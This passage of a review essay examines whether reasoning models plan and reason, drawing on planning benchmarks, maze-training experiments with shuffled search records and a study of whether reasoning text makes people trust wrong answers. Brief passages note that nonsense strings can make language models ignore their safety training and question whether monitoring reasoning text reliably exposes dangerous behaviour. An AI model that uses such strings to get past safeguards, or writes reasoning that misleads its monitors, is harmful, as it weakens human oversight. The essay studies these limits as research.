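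| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar are strong planners to compare against, since each had won a track of the 2023 competition.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu matters less than the fact that a general-purpose model came close to the planners. The lead comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches for children and collecting spanners, where Gemini solved 89 of 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu was ahead by 181 to 156. Gemini did worst in Sokoban and Rovers, solving about a third of the problems in each. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any model did.

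The scrambled problems are a better test of Kambhampati's argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems out of 245, but its reasoning text shows that it often worked out which domain a problem came from. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (a delivery domain) and Floortile (painting floor patterns), and never in the other four. In the domains it recognised, it could have used methods from its training.

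But recognising a domain doesn't seem to have made much difference to Gemini's score. It lost seven problems in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it didn't. If it had been relying on remembered methods, it should have lost many more in the unrecognised domains.

Corrêa and colleagues present their results as overturning the earlier conclusion that LLMs can't plan reliably, but their table supports Kambhampati more than that suggests. GPT-4.1, which has no special training to reason, solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with scrambled ones, which is the pattern he had described. Companies can now get better planning from a language model by training it further.

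### Which of the 2024 objections still stand

In 2024, Kambhampati's group criticized o1 because its accuracy collapsed on longer problems, a weakness that later models have largely overcome. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. However, long plans aren't necessarily hard to find. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first, an easy method that needs no search.

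In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on even longer problems, in which it had to dig blocks out of many towers and stack them in a given order. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks, while LAMA got stuck at around 25. Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the plan, which is consistent with working through the moves one by one.

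The comparison with planners is lopsided because Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem. Each wanted block also sat in its own tower, so the problem split into easy, independent parts. The claim that Gemini tracks the shortest possible plan with "near-perfect precision" is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. Gemini solved about 58 percent of these problems but found a shortest plan for only 21 percent. When two wanted blocks shared a tower, it still solved about 58 percent but found a shortest plan for only 10 percent.

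Other researchers have seen reasoning models fail on much shorter plans. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-oss 120B all got worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

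The models seem to have failed more at counting than at planning. They received the corridor as a row of text characters and had to give exactly the right number of moves within a limit on output length. Monti and colleagues suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each square could explain the results. With a 2 percent error rate per square, a model would get 60 percent of 25-square corridors right but 13 percent of 100-square ones. PDDL gives every location a name, which may be why GPT-5 solved some far more complicated Sokoban problems in the competition test. Real tasks also involve counting, though, and a plan that is one step short still fails.

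*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on sliding-tile puzzles. An outside program listed the valid moves at each turn, so the models couldn't break the rules, but none of them solved a single puzzle. In every trial, GPT-5-Thinking returned to a position it had already visited, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 percent of trials. The prompts told the models their previous move. If that was all the history they had, the looping is less surprising, because avoiding it requires remembering earlier positions. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

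The objection about renaming has weakened a lot, but renaming still hurts some models much more than others. With scrambled names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer problems, GPT-5 26 percent fewer and DeepSeek R1 41 percent fewer. On PlanBench, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, averaged about 97 percent without help over four sets of problems. One set was Mystery Blocksworld, and the scores varied so little between sets that the Mystery score must have been about 95 percent or higher. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help on the same sets. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote Blocksworld as a puzzle about moving nodes around a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large problems in this form, though it began failing on smaller ones than before, at around 90 wanted blocks.

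None of this work tests whether the newer models can tell when a problem has no solution. Corrêa and colleagues report nothing on impossible problems. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten, such as moving balls with a robot whose grippers can never pick one up. The models recognised that a problem was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 percent, and called a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. But the researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so the result is little evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 would do. o1-preview's 27 percent on impossible problems is also a poor guide to those models, because they have improved so much on everything else.

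R1's lower price showed that reasoning models don't have to cost as much as o1. But Corrêa and colleagues note that their planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory, and the models used orders of magnitude more energy. Planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which the competition test didn't require. Kambhampati's advice to use a planner still makes sense for problems already written in PDDL.

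The objection that these models can't guarantee a correct plan applies whatever their score. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and identifying those failures required the validator VAL. If nobody has written a formal description of the problem for a validator to use, a better model makes fewer errors but doesn't help the user find the ones that remain.

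## Training experiments and user studies on what reasoning text does

Reasoning models write text before answering, and it often reads like a person working through the problem. The usual explanation of the models' success is that they learned to reason by producing such text. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati and colleagues offer a different account, using DeepSeek's R1 as their main example.

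R1 began as an ordinary LLM that could already write worked solutions, because its training data contained some. DeepSeek then trained it further in a loop:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check.
2. It writes several attempts, each with intermediate tokens followed by a marked answer.
3. The program scores each attempt on the answer alone.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, including whatever text came before the answer.

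After many rounds of training, more of the model's first guesses pass the check. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as compiling reasoning into retrieval. LLM-Modulo uses a verifier to check each answer after a user asks a question, whereas R1 used one only during training. This training needs an LLM that already gets some answers right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Kambhampati and colleagues expect it to gradually increase the length of problem a model can handle, because they don't think it teaches a procedure that works at any length.

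This fits the rapid progress in maths and programming, where programs can check answers. But the same loop could also teach a general procedure, so the claim that the result is still retrieval needs separate evidence.

The group has looked for that evidence mainly in the intermediate tokens. R1 can write over 30 pages on a simple problem, and readers can interpret its ordinary language in several ways, so it is very hard to tell whether the text is valid reasoning. The group therefore trained small models to write text that a program could check.

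### Mazes with checkable records

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included records of a standard search algorithm, A*, which keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. At each step it picks the open cell *n* with the lowest *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It closes that cell, adds the free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal.

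The record has one entry for every cell that A* adds or closes, with the cell's coordinates and both costs. A checker can replay these entries and catch any mistake, such as walking into a wall or closing a cell that was never open.

The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so earlier training could not affect the results. One model, trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes, solved 79.9 percent of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7 percent of its correct paths followed a fully valid record. Another, trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2 percent of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1 percent of its correct paths followed a fully valid record.

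Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid record doesn't reliably predict a correct answer. That seems harsh for the loop-free model, since a single error invalidates a record that may be thousands of tokens long. But the connection weakened on harder mazes in a separate test, where they trained a model on records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 percent of the model's correct paths had valid records. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16.2 percent, and 51.8 percent of its correct paths had valid records.

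### Records from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's search. The table shows how many test mazes the models solved.

| Training mazes | Record in the training examples | Loop-free mazes | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
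| Loop-free | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | From another maze | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record, yet they mostly did as well as the others or better. When the researchers repeated the random-wall experiment from different starting weights, the models trained on shuffled records again scored higher on random walls, with 86.8 percent against 64.9 percent.

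The model trained without the reasoning text solved only a tenth of the loop-free mazes, so the text clearly helped. But it can't have helped by describing a search of the maze being solved. The extra tokens might be enough to explain the improvement, because they give a network more computation before it has to answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

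Mixing correct and shuffled records worked slightly worse than using either kind alone. With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy was 64.7 percent when a quarter of the records were shuffled, 61.8 percent with half and 60 percent with three quarters. When all the records were shuffled, accuracy was at least as high as when all were correct. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent text matters more than correct text, although these differences are small.

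Next, they rewarded the models for correct paths, much as DeepSeek had with R1. The random-wall model trained on correct records went from 56.2 to 89.1 percent correct paths, but the share of those paths with valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The loop-free model also improved, from 79.9 to 89.6 percent, and about 98 percent of its correct paths still had valid records. So rewarding correct paths doesn't always make the records less valid, but it doesn't ensure that they stay valid either. The loop-free model trained on shuffled records reached 99.5 percent correct paths but wrote no valid records.

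The length of the text was also a poor measure of how hard a problem was. The group gave the loop-free model 100 grids with only open space between start and goal. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers think unfamiliar problems cause long outputs, whether or not the problems are difficult.

Their own data suggest a narrower conclusion, that the model wrote more for harder problems only on the kind of maze it had trained on. The rank correlation between the length of the model's record and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on new loop-free mazes, the kind used in training, and 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

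### Pretrained models

The maze models had not been trained on natural language, whereas frontier reasoning models start from LLMs. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They used 50,000 loop-free mazes and wrote the records as English sentences.

| Record in the training examples | Loop-free, as in training | Loop-free, short dead ends | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
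|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| From another maze | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

These results look closer to the opposite of those from the small models, though the researchers call them "largely consistent". Training on correct records gave the best score on four of the five kinds of maze, and training on shuffled records did worse than training on no records on four. When the model had trained on correct records, every correct path it gave through a loop-free maze came after a valid record. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have seen mazes in pretraining, which would explain why it needed so little help.

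In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on questions about short passages. The reasoning text gave the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. For example, to say where else a person worked while employed at one university, a model had to recognise that the question was about overlapping dates and find the right job in a list. In the incorrect version, both the type and the fact were wrong, but the final answer was still right.

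| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct text | Incorrect text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple stories | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
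| Simple stories | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect text gave the best results only for the two smaller models on questions about dates. In most comparisons, training on answers alone did about as well as training with any text, so these tests provide little evidence about why text helps when it does. The exception is Qwen on web searches, where correct text raised the score by about 23 points and incorrect text by about 17. Most of that benefit didn't depend on the text being correct, though some of it apparently did.

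### What readers make of the text

In the same paper, Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning text on a five-point scale for qualities such as clarity and consistency. R1's original text scored between 3.3 and 3.5, and the short, rule-based explanations from the previous experiment scored between 4.6 and 4.9. Yet models fine-tuned on R1's text were generally the most accurate, and those fine-tuned on the short explanations were the least accurate. The text people find clearest therefore isn't necessarily the best training material. This doesn't show that being hard to read is an advantage, because R1's text is also much longer and contains more worked detail.

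Kambhampati's more serious worry is that reasoning text makes people believe wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) with 125 high school graduates in five groups. Each person judged eight of R1's answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most of them would find too hard to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment.

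| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and summaries can make it harder to spot wrong answers. The group's later position paper claims that both make users more likely to accept wrong answers than if they saw only the answer. The figures don't support either claim. People who saw R1's text accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and people who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer. The full text did make people accept more answers overall, 64.5 percent compared with 57.3 percent,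 but the extra ones were correct.

Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and the increase was roughly four judgments out of about 100 per group. The lower rate for arguments on both sides is promising but is also based on small numbers.

Participants' ratings of the text support the worry better. They called R1's text helpful in 56.5 percent of cases and accepted 86.7 percent of the answers in those cases, although only half of all the answers in the study were right. When they didn't find the text helpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged more accurately. This suggests that text they found helpful convinced them too easily. But they rated the text after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

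### What the position paper claims

The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens make models more accurate and that the text sometimes has a meaning people can follow. But they argue that it does not have to have one, so users cannot rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer. They recommend checking the answer itself.

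They make an exception for messages to other software. When a model searches the web or runs a program, it has to send instructions the tool can process, and their effects may be impossible to undo.

As a possible explanation of why the tokens help, they suggest that a model learns to add useful material to its own prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some additional text *PA* that makes a correct solution more likely:

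P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

Here LLM(*x*) is the model's output for prompt *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task. Training a reasoning model then amounts to learning a function that produces a suitable *PA* for each task. The formula does not require *PA* to be readable. The researchers note that strings of apparent nonsense can make LLMs ignore their safety training, which shows that unreadable text can have large effects on output.

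They call the idea speculative, and the inequality can't settle the dispute because it restates the fact that the text helps without explaining how. A valid proof written before the answer would also satisfy it, as would a hint, a row of dots or another maze's search record.

*State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens store the state of a computation from one step to the next, but that reading them as English may not reveal that state. This agrees with Kambhampati about what readers can learn from the text, but it also means that the text helps the model work out the answer. The shuffled records are hard to reconcile with this account, because a record of another maze contains no information about the current one.

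Safety researchers have asked companies to keep reasoning text readable so that people can monitor models for dangerous behavior. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to depend on such monitoring without better evidence that the text reflects what the model is computing.

### The dispute over frontier models

In July 2026, Quanta asked Kambhampati about an OpenAI reasoning model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, in May. "We are in wondrous times," he replied. But he no longer describes such models as approximate reasoners, the term his group used for o1 in 2024. His working hypothesis is that they perform approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate tokens to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He thinks the models were trained on so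 many examples of solution steps that they can piece together a plausible answer, usually without learning the underlying algorithm.

If stitching steps together can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, then "retrieval" includes much of what most people would call reasoning. Researchers can still test the part of Kambhampati's hypothesis about algorithms by giving models problems much longer than those in training.

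Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025, though he didn't name Kambhampati. One was Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, and that their reasoning effort fell as they neared that point. Bubeck told Quanta that these results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

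Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone could read its chain of thought for the unit distance proof. But the text OpenAI had published was a summary that two experts rewrote with help from another OpenAI model. Although the proof shows what the model can do, the rewritten summary can't show how much the original chain of thought contributed.

Philosopher Hendrik Kempt and computer scientist Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) that a model which imitates thinking out loud, tests possible paths and corrects itself is doing a kind of reasoning, even if it lacks human understanding. They accept that this reasoning is brittle, because the model has no common sense or experience of the world. Their argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses reasoning models merely because they imitate people. But it doesn't answer Kambhampati's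 main objection, because Kempt and Lavie assume that the model builds on what it has written, and the shuffled mazes show that a model can benefit from text without doing that.

Some findings from the small models should hold at any size. Text can improve answers without being about the problem, and training that rewards only answers does not directly reward valid text. These are possibilities, though, and the maze experiments don't show how often they occur in frontier models. The tests with 8-billion-parameter models, where correct text beat incorrect text in most comparisons, suggest that content matters more in models already trained on language. The finding about length may not hold for frontier models, since Gemini 3 Pro wrote more for longer Blocksworld plans.

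Studies of larger models have had mixed results. Quanta reports that researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps in leading open models had little effect on the answers to maths questions, which leaves many steps that did matter. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models were mostly robust to changes to their reasoning text, except changes of style. The models may have ignored the altered text, as Kambhampati would expect, or they may have corrected its errors, which would mean that they were using the text.

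All the researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that negative results, especially from smaller open models, might not apply to the newest systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their models' original reasoning text private, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on it.
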